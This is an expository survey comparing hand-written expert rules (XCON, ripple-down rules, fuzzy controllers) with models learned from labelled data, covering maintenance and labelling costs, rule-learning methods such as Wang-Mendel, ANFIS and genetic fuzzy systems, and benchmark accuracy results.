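The best-known warning about upkeep is XCON, a rule-based program that the computer maker DEC used to check customers' orders. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components. XCON added any missing parts and worked out how everything fitted together.

DEC began the project with a group at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that the 1980 prototype had roughly 750 rules and that DEC put more than 50 person-years into developing it into a product with about 3,500. Each additional working rule therefore took about one person-week. That time presumably also covered testing and software work, so writing the rule itself took much less than a week.

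Bobrow and colleagues report that just under 40 per cent of the added rules were major refinements to the program's knowledge and another 10 per cent were minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent covered new jobs such as laying out cables. So about half of the added rules improved what the program already did.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid to be the most serious drawback of the approach.

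XCON configured more than 97 per cent of VAX orders, and Bobrow and colleagues considered its maintenance expensive but well justified by the savings. DEC's three earlier attempts used conventional programming and failed at least partly because the programs were hard to understand and change. According to Wright, DEC estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the underlying product knowledge changed each year, so any program for this job would have needed constant updating. With rules, it also became increasingly difficult to make each change without upsetting other rules.

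### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules are a method for avoiding that difficulty. They grew out of frustration with Garvan ES1, a medical expert system that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports. It had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses, and its maintainers could add only about two rules a day. Compton and Jansen proposed the new method in 1988. The expert writes no general rules in advance and only corrects the system when it gets a real case wrong:

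1. The rule base starts with a single default conclusion, usually the most common one. In pathology this might be that the results need no comment.
2. The system processes cases as they come in, and the expert checks its conclusions. If a conclusion is right, there is nothing to do.
3. If it is wrong, the expert enters the correct one. The system retrieves the earlier case that led to the faulty rule, which it has kept as that rule's "cornerstone case".
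4. The expert picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the old one. These become the conditions of a new rule.
5. The system attaches the new rule to the faulty one as an exception and stores the new case with it. If the new rule would change the conclusion for other stored cases, the system shows them to the expert, who can add conditions to exclude them.

In the method's pure form, nobody ever edits or deletes an old rule.

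Richards illustrates this with animals. For the first case, a frog, the expert writes the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog". The second case is a leopard, which doesn't croak, so the expert adds a separate rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard. The next case is a toad that croaks and has black spots. The system answers "frog" because the frog rule comes first. The expert compares the toad with the stored frog, sees that only the toad has short back legs, and adds an exception that a croaking animal with short back legs is a toad. The system still classifies the original frog as a frog.

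Writing an exception to a rule requires the kind of knowledge that experts find easiest to give. If the frog rule misclassifies a toad, they only have to say how it differs from the frog they saw earlier, not define a toad. They also don't have to remember the other rules, since the exception applies only to cases that reach the frog rule.

One weakness is that the expert may have to correct the same mistake in several places if several rules can lead to it. Richards cites studies in which two or three corrections were usually enough. Commercial versions can copy a correction to the other rules that would make the same mistake.

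PEIRS was the first ripple-down rules system in routine use. It commented on chemical pathology reports, including thyroid tests and blood gases, and grew to over 950 rules in nine months. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of the normal job, without programming. The method originally allowed only one conclusion per case, so reports that needed several comments required duplicate rules. A later version allows several. When the developers rebuilt the older Garvan system with ripple-down rules, its 650 rules were reduced to about 550 simpler ones, and rules were added at ten an hour instead of two a day.

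### Seventy-seven seconds a rule

The most detailed figures come from LabWizard, a commercial version sold by the Australian company Pacific Knowledge Systems. The company logged what pathologists did with the software at a large private practice. Over 29 months, the software interpreted about 6.3 million cases and the pathologists added 16,558 rules, or roughly one for every 380 cases. Writing the rules took 353 hours, an average of 77 seconds each.

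Richards reports that the time per rule did not increase as the rule base grew, even to thousands of rules. A later analysis of the company's logs, *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, however large or old the rule base was. It does not show whether experts outside pathology would do the same.

The 77 seconds cover only the time an expert spends on a rule after noticing a mistake. They exclude the initial set-up and the time spent reading reports to find mistakes, although pathologists had to review reports anyway. Richards notes that during set-up a knowledge engineer will probably have to help decide which features describe a case, prepare the data and train the expert. The researchers who published the figures also had a financial interest in the company. But the gap between about a minute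 and XCON's person-week is far too large for these omissions to explain fully. Part of the remaining gap exists because attaching a comment to a report is simpler than designing a working computer.

Hospitals still use Pacific Knowledge Systems' software. *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* describes a recent installation in Valencia that screens laboratory results for chronic kidney disease. The study team itself designed the decision logic.

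It is less clear how well the method would work for fuzzy rules. An ordinary exception replaces the conclusion of the rule above it, but in a standard fuzzy system every rule that fires contributes to the output. The faulty rule would therefore keep some of its influence after the correction, and the new rule would slightly change the answers for nearby cases. The system could still rerun the stored cases after each correction, but someone would have to decide how large a change in the answers matters. Richards mentions an extension for fuzzy domains called fuzzy ROCH, in which the expert first builds a hierarchy of concepts and then adds cases and rules.

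### What labels cost

A learned model doesn't need hand-written rules, but it needs examples labelled with known answers. In some tasks, labelling takes almost no work because instruments record the answers. A plant that logs its temperatures and valve positions already has data for predicting one from the other. For the dyeing models, a laboratory had to dye and measure 120 samples. Labelling takes the most work when an expert has to judge each example.

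*tagtog* presents a tool for marking gene names in scientific articles and includes a timed test with a maize expert. The expert took 6 hours and 34 minutes to label 20 documents by hand, or about 20 minutes each. A model trained on those documents then suggested labels for 20 more, which the expert corrected in 4 hours and 5 minutes. But in *eyeNotate* (2025), three people labelling eye-tracking recordings took on average 3.44 per cent longer with a model's suggestions than without them.

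Times per label leave out a lot of work, just as the 77 seconds do. *Moving the mountain* measured how much work it took to convert published descriptions of vertebrate anatomy into a form computers can search. The unit of work was a "character", a trait that varies between species.

| Work included | Characters per hour |
|---|---|
| Labelling alone, in a short experiment | 13.5 |
| Labelling alone, in the full project | 1.84 |
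| All work on the full project | 0.65 |

The full project took 4,136 hours, of which only 1,467 went into labelling the characters. The rest went into preparing data, labelling species, building a shared vocabulary and discussing problems. An estimate based on the short experiment would have been off by a factor of about 20.

Labels also contain mistakes that someone has to find. *SALUS* (2026) deals with collections of questions and database queries that developers use to test AI systems. Checking whether an expert's query answers the question takes another expert, and the collections are too large to check in full. *SALUS* uses automatic checks to pick out suspicious entries.

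Once good labels exist, the remaining labour can be small. *Identifying gene and protein mentions in text using conditional random fields* (2005) describes a model trained on 7,500 sentences that other people had already labelled. Building it took a few days of work and about 15 hours of computing. But labour and computing are hard to combine into a single figure. *Head–Body–Tail Segmentation of Poultry 3D Point Clouds Under Different Annotation Budgets* compares a hand-made rule, which needs no labels, with neural networks trained on 500, 1,000 and 1,400 labelled scans of birds. It reports the labelling effort and the need for training separately, because how to weigh one against the other depends on the staff and hardware available.

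### Rule writing and labelling on the same task

The fairest way to compare the labour is to give similar people the same task and time them. Ngai and Yarowsky did this in *Rule Writing or Annotation* (2000), using the task of marking simple noun phrases, such as "the man" in "the man ran". Seven graduate students labelled sentences, and 17 advanced computer science students wrote rules as text patterns. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly marked sentences.

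An algorithm chose each new batch of sentences for the students to label. It trained three models on the sentences labelled so far and picked the 50 new ones on which the models disagreed most. In a separate simulation, choosing sentences this way roughly halved the number needed for a given accuracy. The students labelled ten batches, taking about 17 minutes per batch. The rule writers spent between 1.5 and 9 hours, averaging 5.

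Ngai and Yarowsky then compared all seven labellers with only the six best rule writers. The models trained on labels still did better on average for every amount of time spent. The difference was statistically significant up to at least two and a half hours, after which the rule writers' results varied too much to tell.

They also explain why the gap might keep growing. Each sentence can be labelled without thinking about the previous ones, whereas a new rule can interfere with any earlier rule. Two people's labels can go into one file, but merging two lists of rules is very difficult. A better learning algorithm can also make use of old labels, while old rules do not improve.

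The result applies most directly to tasks like this one, where almost anyone can label an example in seconds and the rules have many exceptions. It applies less to running a kiln, where an operator may know a few rules that cover most situations. The students also wrote an ordered list of interacting rules, which ripple-down rules were designed to avoid.

*Snorkel* (2017) found the opposite result with a method that uses hand-written rules to label data for training a model. In this method, called data programming, an expert writes short programs called labelling functions. One might label two people as married if the word "wife" appears between their names. Each function can label a case or abstain, and many of the labels are wrong. An algorithm estimates each function's reliability from how often the functions agree, combines their outputs into labels for a large collection of cases, and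 trains a model on the result.

The trained model can handle cases that the rules miss. One sentence in a medical data set described a disease appearing after a patient received magnesium. None of the 33 labelling functions labelled it, but a neural network trained on their labels for other sentences recognised the causal link.

For the user study, 15 biomedical researchers attended a workshop, and all but one, who declined, wrote functions to find married couples in news articles. They had 2.5 hours to write them, in a day that included about seven hours of teaching and practice. For comparison, the Snorkel team trained models on about 2,500 labels, the number that crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

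The team measured the results with the F1 score. Precision is the share of the couples a model reports that really are couples, and recall is the share of the real couples that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models trained on the researchers' functions averaged an F1 of 30.4 out of 100, against 20.9 for those trained on the hand-labelled data. The best participant reached 48.7. These scores are fairly low. A model trained on the full set of hand-made labels reached 54.2, as did one trained on functions that the Snorkel team wrote. The study therefore supports the claim that functions save time at the start, but its participants did not match the quality of the full hand-labelled set.

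The functions' votes are easy to combine if their errors are independent. Each vote can then raise or lower the odds, as in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025), which also uses a small labelled set. If a function votes yes on 60 per cent of relevant search results and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones, a yes multiplies the odds of relevance by six. Two such votes multiply them by 36, which raises a 10 per cent chance of relevance to 80 per cent. Unlike the fuzzy minimum in Elkan's melon example, this calculation lets two clues support each other. But experts often write near-copies of the same rule, and their errors are then not independent. *Snorkel* gives an extreme case with five identical functions that are no better than chance and five independent ones that are 99 per cent accurate. An algorithm that assumes independence treats the agreement among the copies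 as evidence of quality, so it rates the copies as perfect and the accurate functions as no better than chance.

Later models need fewer labels because they have already learned a great deal from other text, which makes the case for labelling functions less obvious. Zhu and colleagues found that on many standard tests, training such a model on 50 correct labels worked as well as some methods based on labelling functions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the standard tests were too easy. They measured how many correct labels ordinary training needs to catch up with methods that also use the functions. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six older tests, but more than 1,000 on two harder ones, sorting banking queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31. On a third harder test, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, ordinary training did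 not catch up using the labels available. A law graduate student had written the functions for that task after looking at 24 examples.

The crossover point is measured in labels, though, not hours. At the ten seconds per label from the Snorkel study, 1,000 labels take less than three hours, and writing the 209 labelling functions used in the banking task could easily take longer. If a lawyer must read a clause for two minutes to produce each label, 1,000 labels take 33 hours and the functions look much more attractive. So which method takes less labour depends mainly on how long an expert needs for one label. Software is also changing the cost of both. *The ALCHEmist* (2024) claims in its full title to automate labelling at one five-hundredth of the cost of having a language model label the data directly.

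### Keeping a model up to date

Neither kind of model stays correct when its task changes. The owner first has to notice the problem, which usually takes fresh cases with known answers. To estimate an error rate of about 5 per cent to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the number of cases needed is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.

Checking a system against expert labels takes a little over an hour at ten seconds per label and almost a full working day at one minute. The time is the same for hand-written rules and neural networks, and the owner has to repeat the check regularly. LabWizard avoids much of this extra work because the pathologists are already reading the reports. They could correct a learned model used in the same way with just as little extra work.

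Updating a learned model means collecting new examples, removing those that no longer apply, retraining and testing the result. For small models, labelling often costs more than computing, unless the labels come from instruments. Ngai and Yarowsky assumed 12 dollars an hour for the labeller and 24 cents an hour for the computer.

Rules have an advantage when someone knows about a change before there is any data on it. DEC's engineers could write rules for a new computer from its design documents, before any customer had ordered one. A model that learned only from past orders would have had no data on it. Hand-written labelling functions can also carry over to a related task. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated voice assistant requests from other languages into English, then reused functions written for English requests.

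Learned models are easier to update when a process drifts in ways that instruments record but nobody can describe, as when a machine wears out. Retraining takes little expert time, whereas updating a hand-written fuzzy controller requires someone who can tell which of its rules or membership curves no longer fit.

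## Can the rules be learned from data instead?

If a task has recorded examples, an algorithm can do much of the work of building and updating a rule base. It can choose the rules, the numbers that define their fuzzy sets and conclusions, or both. The main methods differ in which of these they choose and how they search.

### Wang-Mendel: one rule per example

Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples*, proposed one of the simplest methods. Someone first divides the range of every variable into named fuzzy sets. The algorithm then goes through the examples once:

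1. For each value in an example, find the fuzzy set in which it has the highest degree.
2. Write a rule that connects the names of the input sets to the name of the output set.
3. Multiply all the degrees, including the output's, to get the rule's importance.
4. Where rules have the same IF part but different conclusions, keep only the most important one.

The original method also merges the result with rules from experts.

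This example uses four dyed samples with invented measurements. Each fuzzy set is a triangle that falls to zero at its neighbours' peaks. Low, medium and high temperature peak at 100, 115 and 130 °C, and the three concentration sets peak at 0, 3 and 6 per cent. Weak, medium and strong colour peak at a K/S of 0, 15 and 30.

| Sample | Temperature | Concentration | K/S | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
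| A | 127 °C: high, 0.8 | 5.4%: high, 0.8 | 27: strong, 0.8 | 0.512 |
| B | 124 °C: high, 0.6 | 4.8%: high, 0.6 | 21: medium, 0.6 | 0.216 |
| C | 118 °C: medium, 0.8 | 3.0%: medium, 1 | 12: medium, 0.8 | 0.640 |
| D | 103 °C: low, 0.8 | 5.7%: high, 0.9 | 3: weak, 0.8 | 0.576 |

The rules from samples A and B have the same IF part but give different colours. A's rule is more important, so B's is dropped, leaving three rules. For the bath in sample B, A's rule fires at 0.36 and C's at 0.16, using the product for AND. Averaging the peaks of their conclusions gives a K/S of 25.4, compared with the measured 21.

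Keeping only the strongest rule makes the method sensitive to bad data. Suppose a faulty instrument had recorded a K/S of 1.5 for sample A. The rule from that sample would then be that a hot, concentrated bath gives a weak colour, with an importance of 0.576. The method would keep this rule even if a hundred samples like B conflicted with it.

In *A Linear-Complexity Rule Base Generation Method for Fuzzy Systems*, Duţu, Mauris and Bolon describe a later version by Wang that averages the outputs of all the examples with the same IF part, weighting each example by how well it fits that IF part. The faulty reading and sample B would average 8.5, which the method labels "medium". In a test on a simple function of two inputs, this version had a mean squared error of 0.0197, compared with 0.0890 for the original. Both versions had the same nine IF parts, so the difference came entirely from the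 conclusions. A genetic search for conclusions that work well together lowered the error to 0.0146 but had to try 2,700 rule bases. Duţu and colleagues reached the same error in 15 trials by testing the second most important rule in each conflict.

Wang-Mendel can't produce more rules than there are examples, so it avoids the exponential growth in the number of rules. But with ten inputs and five sets each, 120 examples would leave more than 9.7 million combinations of sets without a rule.

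### ANFIS: fitting the numbers

Jang (1993) showed in *ANFIS* (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system) how to train a fuzzy system in much the same way as a neural network. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes the Takagi-Sugeno calculation, with the product for AND, as a five-layer network. The third layer divides each rule's firing strength by the sum of all the firing strengths, which gives that rule's weight in the output.

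The usual training method alternates between two steps. The first holds the fuzzy sets fixed and fits the formulas. Each rule's share is then known for every example, so the output is linear in the unknown coefficients, and least squares finds their best values directly.

The second step holds the formulas fixed and moves the sets by gradient descent. If a rule has a Gaussian set with centre m and width s that no other rule uses, a small increase in m changes the output y at the rate

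share × (z − y) × (x − m) / s²

where x is the input and z is the value of the rule's formula. Suppose the prediction is too low for a bath at 123 °C, and a rule whose "high temperature" is centred at 129 °C gives a higher value than the system as a whole. Then z − y is positive and x − m is negative, so lowering the centre raises the prediction. This one sample pulls "high" towards 123 °C. The algorithm adds up the pulls from all the samples before it moves the set, whereas a designer tuning by hand may be looking at only one bad prediction.

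Wu and colleagues warn that ANFIS easily overfits. The dyer's sets allow 18 combinations of temperature, time and concentration. With a rule for each combination, four coefficients per rule and 16 more numbers for the eight input sets, the algorithm would have to fit 88 numbers to at most 120 samples. One remedy that Wu and colleagues developed, DropRule, leaves out randomly chosen rules during training. They adapted it from dropout, which does the same with the units of a neural network.

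### Why this is ordinary regression

Methods like dropout carry over because some fuzzy systems compute exactly the same function as radial basis function networks, a type of neural network. Jang and Sun (1993) showed this in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*. Each unit in such a network has a centre and responds less the further the input is from it.

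To see the connection, take a rule with two Gaussian conditions of equal width and multiply their degrees:

exp(−(x₁ − m₁)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x₂ − m₂)² / 2s²) = exp(−[(x₁ − m₁)² + (x₂ − m₂)²] / 2s²)

The expression in square brackets is the squared distance between the input and the point (m₁, m₂), so the rule's firing strength is the response of a unit centred at that point. If every rule's conclusion is a constant and both systems take a weighted average, they produce the same output for every input.

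Wu and colleagues also describe a more general network by Hunt and others that allows different widths, linear formulas as outputs, and units that use only some of the inputs. This network covers most Takagi-Sugeno systems with Gaussian sets. It also covers the eight hand-written dyeing rules if AND is the product and the output is the average of the centres. The rules are then equivalent to a network with eight units, and nobody could tell from its outputs whether a dyer wrote it or an algorithm fitted it.

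Fitting such a system is therefore a regression problem. If the sets are fixed and each rule's conclusion is a constant, it is a linear regression with the rules' shares as inputs. If the sets are fitted too, the regression is nonlinear.

The equivalence is less exact during training. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks"*, point out that fuzzy rules usually share their sets. For example, a rule for hot, dry weather and a rule for hot, wet weather both use the same curve for "hot". The corresponding network units have separate centres, which training can move apart. Converting the network back into rules then gives two different definitions of "hot". Andersen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the units on a common grid. Jang replied that the original result concerned only the finished systems' outputs, not their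 training.

### Evolving rules against a score

Gradient descent needs to know how the error changes when a number changes slightly, which doesn't work for choosing whole rules. Genetic fuzzy systems need only a score for each candidate. Galea, Shen and Levine (2004), in *Evolutionary approaches to fuzzy modelling for classification*, review many variants, which share a basic procedure:

1. Create a population of candidates, often at random.
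2. Score each one, for example by its accuracy on the training data.
3. Make new candidates by combining parts of good ones and changing some parts at random.
4. Replace the weaker candidates and repeat.

In one of the first such systems, from 1991, Thrift wrote the whole rule base as a string of integers. With two inputs and three sets each, the string has nine places, one for each combination of sets. If 0 means no rule and 1, 2 and 3 mean weak, medium and strong, the three rules from the Wang-Mendel example become 001020003. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 such strings, few enough for a computer to try them all. The dyer's 18 combinations and five classes of colour give about 10¹⁴ strings, so a selective search is useful.

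A candidate can be a single rule or an entire rule base. Scoring single rules takes less computation, but the algorithm has to keep the population varied so that the rules together cover the task. Scoring whole rule bases accounts for how the rules interact. The fuzzy sets can also evolve, either after the rules or alongside them.

The score can also come from a simulation, so nobody has to know the right output at each moment. However, evolutionary methods need many trials, and Wu and colleagues say they may be too slow to be practical on large data sets.

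### From a decision tree to fuzzy rules

Romanov, Filippov and Yarushkina (2025), in *An Approach to Generating Fuzzy Rules for a Fuzzy Controller*, turn the sharp rules along a decision tree's paths into fuzzy ones. One of their data sets gives the density of a liquid at different temperatures and with different amounts of two metal oxides. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a tree and write out each path as a rule.
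2. Where a path tests the same input several times, keep at most one lower and one upper limit.
3. Merge rules whose conditions are now identical, and average their conclusions.
4. Replace each range with a single value.
5. Replace each value with the name of the fuzzy set it fits best.
6. If several fuzzy rules now share an IF part but differ in their conclusions, keep one of them.

For density, 34 paths became 24 rules after the third step and 15 at the end. Romanov and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² fell only slightly, from 0.99 for the tree to 0.97 for the fuzzy rules, but it fell to 0.87 when every variable had just three sets.

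When a path sets several limits on the same variable, the second step oddly keeps the loosest one. For example, one path requires a temperature above 32.5, above 55 and above 62.5 °C, which together mean above 62.5 °C, but the algorithm keeps only the 32.5 limit. Paths through a tree never overlap, so with the tightest limits no two rules would have had identical conditions and the third step would have had nothing to merge. The reduction from 34 rules to 24 therefore comes entirely from loosening the conditions. This did little harm on a small, clean data set, but it could do more on others.

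### Letting an expert write the rules and data set the numbers

Expert knowledge can also be combined with learning from data. Hüllermeier's *From knowledge-based to data-driven fuzzy modeling* describes a design in which the expert writes the rules and an algorithm fits the numbers. Karr did this with a genetic algorithm in the early 1990s, as Xiong and Litz (2002) note. Other designs combine expert rules with learned ones. *A learning process for fuzzy control rules using genetic algorithms* (Herrera, Lozano and Verdegay, 1998) presents a method that generates rules from examples, merges them with any expert rules and removes the redundant ones.

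Keeping the rules fixed helps most when there are few examples. With constant conclusions, the eight dyeing rules leave 21 numbers to fit, compared with 88 for the full set of 18 Takagi-Sugeno rules. The 21 are a centre and a width for each of the eight input sets, and a value for each of the five classes of colour. The expert's rules exclude many functions that would match the examples only by accident, which lowers the risk of overfitting. If the dyer's input sets are also good enough to keep fixed, only the five colour values remain, and linear regression can find them.

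The same restriction does harm when the expert is wrong. Rule 5 predicts a very strong colour at high temperature and concentration, whatever the dyeing time. For a concentrated bath at 130 °C, hardly any other rule fires, so time has almost no effect on the prediction. If the colour in such a bath does keep deepening with time, changing the five output values can't reproduce this. An algorithm that can move the sets might stretch "medium temperature" up to 130 °C so that the rules about time fire there, but this would also change the predictions for cooler baths.

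If the algorithm can't change the expert's rules, more data won't correct mistakes in them. Hüllermeier therefore expects expert knowledge to matter most when data are sparse, and expects purely data-driven models to often be more accurate when data are plentiful. A builder can test the rules by training a second version of the model in which the algorithm can also change them. If that version does clearly better on held-out data, the expert's rules are probably limiting the model's performance.

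### ALPHA

An ambitious example of combining expert knowledge with learning is ALPHA, a program that controls groups of fighter aircraft in simulated combat. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes how the company Psibernetix developed it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. ALPHA uses more than 150 inputs. A flat rule base with only two sets for each of 150 inputs would need about 10⁴⁵ rules.

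ALPHA is a genetic fuzzy tree, in which many small rule bases feed into one another. One estimates the effective range of a threat from its distance and the altitudes of the two aircraft. A second combines this range with the threat's direction and turning rate to rate how defensive ALPHA's aircraft should be, from 0 to 100 per cent. Other branches use this score to plan evasive manoeuvres and choose tactics. Ernest and Cohen accept that splitting the problem like this risks missing some interactions between inputs.

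A learning program called EVE trained all the small rule bases together. It ran each candidate through simulated missions, first against the laboratory's existing controller and later against fixed versions of ALPHA. The score fell whenever ALPHA's aircraft were in danger, so a safe win counted for more than a narrow one. The developers also built in tactics from experienced fighter pilots.

In the reported missions, ALPHA flew four red aircraft against two blue ones. Each blue aircraft had more missiles with a longer range, and a radar plane supported the blue side. All the fighting took place beyond visual range. ALPHA consistently did better than the laboratory's older controller. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who had taught air combat tactics, then took control of the blue aircraft. He could easily beat the older controller, but in repeated attempts against ALPHA he never shot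 down an aircraft and lost every time.

This is impressive but thin evidence. Lee is the only human opponent whose results Ernest and Cohen describe, and they don't say how many missions he flew. They left the formal results to later publications. Lee was also a co-author and had helped to develop ALPHA's tactics. ALPHA had twice as many aircraft, and it wasn't compared with a neural network or any other learned model trained for the same missions.

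It is also unclear how much of the success came from learning. The first version of red ALPHA often suffered heavy losses against a blue version of itself. After Psibernetix and Lee worked out new tactics, it won with few or no losses. This suggests that Lee's contribution was large, but nobody tested a version with the later training but without his tactics.

### Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?

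In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, Hüllermeier (2015) argues that fuzzy methods have added little to machine learning. He had worked in both fields and presented the paper as a subjective view. He writes that most research on fuzzy learning takes a standard method, such as a decision tree, and makes it fuzzy. The resulting model usually still maps exact inputs to exact outputs. It may be more flexible, but an existing non-fuzzy model could provide the same flexibility, and extra flexibility can lead to overfitting. The fuzzy version also often takes more computation.

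He granted that fuzzy rules can produce boundaries that don't run parallel to the axes, and that fuzzy trees give fewer tied scores, which helps when ranking cases. But he saw no contribution to the theory of learning and no "killer application" that only fuzzy logic had made possible. He also thought that fuzzy researchers had isolated themselves and were still working on rule induction, a topic that machine learning researchers had largely exhausted in the 1990s. He saw more promise in using fuzzy logic to formalise learning problems, to transfer knowledge between similar tasks and to represent kinds of uncertainty that probability doesn't capture well.

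Fernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the best case for the other side, though not as a direct reply. They argue that accuracy is not the only goal, because people in medicine or finance also need to understand a decision. Evolutionary methods can search for rule bases that are both accurate and simple, and can offer the user a range to choose from, from short and rough to long and accurate. They see fuzzy rules as a complement to deep learning. They concede that fuzzy rules are not interpretable in themselves, and that fuzzy systems designed mainly for accuracy hardly compare with deep learning.

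They also claim that fuzzy systems cope well with small data sets because the fuzzy sets cover the whole range of every input. This is less convincing, since covering an input's range doesn't provide knowledge about what happens there. In the Wang-Mendel example, the sets cover every temperature and concentration in the range, but six of the nine combinations still have no rule.

The equivalence with radial basis function networks also supports Hüllermeier's argument. If a fitted fuzzy system computes the same function as a standard network, calling it fuzzy doesn't improve its predictions. ALPHA, which appeared a year after his paper, is a candidate for the missing application, but it wasn't compared with other learning methods, so we can't tell from it whether fuzzy logic was necessary.

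His argument is weakest against the mixed design, where the rules let an expert put knowledge into the model before there is much data. But fuzzy rules aren't the only way to do this, since experts can also pass their knowledge to a neural network through the labelling functions in Snorkel.

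## Which gives better answers on new cases?

Nasiri and colleagues compared the hand-written dyeing rules with two kinds of fitted model on seven dyes, using 120 measured samples of each. For every dye, the hand-written rules had the largest error and fitted Takagi-Sugeno rules had the smallest.

Fuzzy pattern trees came in between. Each leaf gives the degree to which a fuzzy condition such as "temperature is high" is true, and each junction combines the degrees below it with some form of AND, OR or average. The result at the top is the degree to which the output is large, and scaling it to the output's range gives the prediction. If K/S can range from 0 to 30, a degree of 0.6 means a K/S of 18.

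The errors come from five-fold cross-validation. Nasiri and colleagues fitted the model to 96 of the 120 samples, used it to predict the other 24, and repeated this with a different fifth left out each time until they had predicted every sample. They ran the whole procedure ten times with new random divisions. The table gives the root mean squared error, in units of K/S.

| Dye | Hand-written Mamdani rules | Fitted Takagi-Sugeno rules | Fitted pattern tree |
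|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 266 | 3.37 | 1.28 | 2.23 |
| Brown 1 | 4.31 | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Blue 56 | 3.80 | 1.46 | 2.74 |
| Red 60 | 4.65 | 2.09 | 3.03 |
| Yellow 7 | 4.91 | 1.11 | 2.29 |
| Yellow 23 | 4.12 | 1.31 | 2.84 |
| Mixture | 3.98 | 1.39 | 1.92 |

For most of the dyes, the comparison was unfair to the expert. The algorithms refitted the whole model for each dye, but Nasiri and colleagues reused the expert's Blue 266 rules unchanged for Brown 1, and apparently also for Blue 56 and Red 60. For the two yellow dyes and the mixture, they adjusted only the temperature sets. They point out that Brown 1 needs less heat than Blue 266 to give a strong colour, and that shifting the temperature sets would have lowered its error.

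On Blue 266, the comparison instead unfairly favours the hand-written rules, because the people who wrote them had already seen the samples. Even so, the fitted rules' error was less than 40 per cent of that of the hand-written rules.

The pattern tree for the mixture has only two conditions. It predicts a strong colour if the concentration and temperature are both high. One of the eight hand-written rules is almost the same, but the tree had less than half the error of the hand-written system. The expert's wording was probably good enough, with most of the error coming from the curves and the arithmetic.

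Cross-validation was a fairly easy test here. The laboratory dyed its samples at only six temperatures, so the training data nearly always included samples at the same temperature as the test samples. Cross-validation never tested predictions at, say, 128 °C. The fitted rules for Blue 266 could do badly there because their "high temperature" set is so narrow. When two of these rules differ only in whether they require a high or a medium temperature, the "high" rule gets less than 1 per cent of their combined weight at 129 °C, 63 per cent at 130 °C, and less than 1 per cent at 131 °C.

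The fitted Takagi-Sugeno rules were also generally not monotone. In this process, K/S never falls when temperature, time or concentration rises, and the measured samples follow this pattern. But the fitted rules can predict a paler fabric from a hotter bath. A pattern tree avoids this if the algorithm may use only "high" sets in its leaves.

### Fitted fuzzy rules on public benchmarks

Few comparisons include rules written by a person. The standard benchmarks are collections of public data sets, and nobody has written rules for most of them. Most comparisons are therefore between fuzzy rules fitted to data and other fitted models, so they test the form of the model and not an expert's knowledge.

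Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, trained three fuzzy classifiers on 40 data sets with between 80 and about 19,000 cases. Each numerical input had three fuzzy sets: low, medium and high. The fuzzy classifiers averaged 70.5, 76.9 and 78.0 per cent accuracy. Even a linear model averaged 82.2 per cent, while a neural network reached 82.8, boosted trees 83.9 and a random forest 85.9.

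An appendix test by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suggests that the three coarse sets did not hold the fuzzy classifiers back, although the researchers suspected they had. They trained another neural network on the degrees of membership instead of the original measurements, and it reached 83.3 per cent, so the sets had kept nearly all the useful information. Most of the loss in accuracy must have come from the next step, where the classifiers combined these degrees using an average of only 7 to 32 rules.

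How a classifier combines its rules also matters. A traditional fuzzy classifier picks the class whose rule fires most strongly. Hüllermeier notes that this gives up much of the interpolation that makes fuzzy systems appealing. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents FLARE, a fuzzy classifier in which each rule adds or subtracts points for each class in proportion to its firing strength. FLARE then picks the class with the most points. In a small model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, "age is young" counts 1.13 points towards the lower income, and "education is very high" counts 0.73 towards the higher one.

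The tests of FLARE used 42 data sets from the OpenML-CC18 collection and 38 tasks from the TabArena collection. The first column of scores is macro-F1, the F1 score calculated for each class and then averaged. The second column is the AUC for the 30 TabArena tasks with two classes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Macro-F1, OpenML-CC18 | AUC, TabArena |
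|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.8 | 0.850 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 78.7 | 0.842 |
| EBM (a sum of learned curves) | 77.9 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| FLARE | 77.7 | 0.825 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.0 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 0.817 |
| Single decision tree | 73.5 | 0.668 |

FLARE did about as well as a random forest and much better than earlier fuzzy classifiers. It was about one point behind boosted trees on OpenML-CC18 and further behind on TabArena, where CatBoost beat it on all 38 tasks. The full version uses about 270 rules on average. The small version uses about 33 and was no better than logistic regression overall.

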